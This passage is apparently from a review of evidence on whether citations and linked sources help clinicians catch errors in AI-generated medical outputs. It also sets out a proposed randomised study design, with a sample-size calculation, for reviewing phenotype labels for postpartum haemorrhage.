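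Chanda and colleagues write in their abstract that citations "created" this asymmetry, which is a stronger claim than the design supports. Every doctor saw citations and judged them after seeing CORA's answer, so a doctor whom the answer had already persuaded may have judged the cited passages generously. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that they did not experimentally vary the quality of the citations, and that the doctor was right and CORA was wrong in only 48 decisions. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain.

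Several studies measure only trust, which is easier to measure than error detection. In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), 30 urologists compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a chatbot that shows previews of its sources. UroBot scored 84% for verifiability and ChatGPT scored 35%. Adams, Marx and colleagues collected 7,476 trust ratings from 356 clinicians in a randomised trial, and found that splitting treatment recommendations into separate claims linked to guidelines had a large effect on trust. These features may well make checking easier, but a rise in trust is weak evidence that people check. Chanda and colleagues cite earlier work in which even citations picked at random raised people's trust.

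Over-reliance does less damage when the model is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 5,264 AI-assisted readings, in which the AI's prediction was wrong only 120 times. Pathologists corrected 477 wrong diagnoses with the AI's help. Accuracy fell in 32 readings, including 12 that met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. Those 12 are 0.2% of all readings, but 10% of those with a wrong prediction.

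### Linked evidence and reviewing time

Searching a patient's record is closer to phenotyping than answering exam questions is. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (Gao, Balu and colleagues, 2026) tested Scout, a tool that searches the record and links each claim to its source. Twenty doctors, nurses and other staff at Duke Health, in North Carolina, each completed ten tasks, such as preparing a case for a cancer meeting. They used Scout for five tasks and the ordinary record system for the other five, in random order, and were told to verify Scout's output.

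With Scout, the average time fell from 9.67 minutes to 6.03, including waiting for the model. Senior physicians scored the results from 0 to 10 without knowing which method had produced them. Accuracy was 0.20 points higher with Scout (95% interval −0.20 to 0.61), which met the trial's standard for being no worse, and completeness was 0.84 points higher. However, the staff rated their own performance slightly lower with Scout, possibly because they had not found the information themselves.

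This result favours the tool as a whole, but the trial wasn't designed to test whether the links help people catch errors. Gao and colleagues planted no mistakes and didn't test a version of Scout without links. Scout also probably made few mistakes to catch. When the researchers checked 187 claims from five outputs by hand, they found six without proper support, two of which were true but lacked a citation.

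Other studies also report faster or more accurate work, with similar gaps:

- In *Matching patients to clinical trials with large language models*, two doctors screened six invented patients for six cancer trials. One doctor assessed each pairing with predictions from a system called TrialGPT, and the other assessed it without. Accuracy was 97.2% with TrialGPT and 91.7% without, which corresponds to 35 and 33 right answers out of 36 and was not a significant difference. Screening time fell by 42.6%, according to *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, which adds that nobody has yet shown the same saving in routine work.
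- *OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)* reports that manual review of eye patients' charts took 25.2 minutes per chart and was 82.28% accurate. On advanced items such as complications after surgery, the AI alone scored 92.62% and reviewers using it scored 95.60%. This suggests that the reviewers corrected more of its errors than they introduced.
- Pharmacists in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* needed 1.12 minutes per prescription with a language model and 2.33 minutes without. The system found the relevant package-insert text for them, but it also selected the prescriptions that looked problematic. Some of the time saved may therefore have come from looking less closely at the rest.

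Users may report saving time even when their work is no faster. *The Daily Dose* (2026) evaluated automatic patient summaries in a radiation oncology department and found that estimates of time saved varied widely between users and did not always correspond to shorter chart review.

The evidence is weaker for omissions. Bedi and colleagues tested CARE, their system for flagging errors in medical summaries, with three clinicians who co-wrote the paper. The clinicians found 9.9 percentage points more of the omissions with the flags than without them, but the difference was not statistically significant. Editing reduced omissions by about 12 points with or without the flags, according to a language model's scores of the edited summaries.

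### A study that would answer the question for phenotyping

None of these experiments gave reviewers the same phenotype label with and without its quotation. A hospital could do this with postpartum haemorrhage, a written definition and three randomly assigned groups of reviewers:

| Group | What reviewers see | Access to the full note |
|---|---|---|
| Label alone | The definition and the model's label | One click away |
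| Label with quotation | The definition, the label and the quotation | One click away |
| Full note | The definition and the note, with no label or quotation | Already open |

The first two groups accept or reject the label. The third group decides whether the patient had a haemorrhage, and the researchers count agreement with the hidden label as acceptance. This group shows how well people do without the model.

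Two clinicians who haven't seen the model's output would first read and label every note, and a third would settle their disagreements. The researchers would then assemble sets of 40 cases, each with eight wrong labels (20%), without telling the reviewers the error rate. The wrong labels and their quotations should come from mistakes a model really made, because quotations for invented mistakes might be too easy to reject. Each set should include earlier haemorrhages, estimates contradicted by a later measurement, and missed cases. A label of "absent" may have no quotation, so the second group would see a log of the search instead.

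The main results would be the share of correct labels accepted, the share of wrong labels rejected and the minutes spent per case. Software should record the time and whether the reviewer opened the note. If reviewers read a quotation instead of opening the note, they could save time but also become more over-reliant.

The number of wrong labels determines how many reviewers the study needs. Suppose reviewers reject 60% of wrong labels without a quotation and the researchers want to detect a rise to 75%. For an 80% chance of finding a difference that large at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent judgements of wrong labels in each group is

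(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 149.

Judgements by the same reviewer tend to be similar, so they carry less information than independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1 and eight wrong labels per reviewer, the number of judgements needed per group grows by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7, to about 253. This requires 32 reviewers per group, or 96 in all, and somewhat more if many of them judge the same cases.

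A 20% error rate may also make reviewers more suspicious than they would be in practice. At 5%, each reviewer would see only two wrong labels in 40 cases, and the study would need about 82 reviewers per group. A compromise would be to run the main study at 20% and repeat it with a smaller group at 5%, to see whether reviewers become much less vigilant.

A phenotyping study should vary the quotations separately from the labels to show whether reviewers respond to a quotation's content or just its presence. Chanda and colleagues propose pairing right and wrong answers with supporting evidence, contradicting evidence, evidence that merely concerns the same topic, and no evidence. In an earlier study, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers secretly replaced the explanations in ten cases with faulty ones to see how doctors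 would respond.

The hospital could then compare how long each kind of check takes with how many errors it catches. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 labels are wrong, that reading the full note takes six minutes and catches 90% of them, and that reading the quotation takes one minute and catches 75%. Reading the full notes would take 100 hours and leave 4 wrong labels, while reading the quotations would take about 17 hours and leave 10. Catching six more errors might be worth the extra 83 hours when counting a trial's adverse events, but probably not when choosing who receives a text message about a study.
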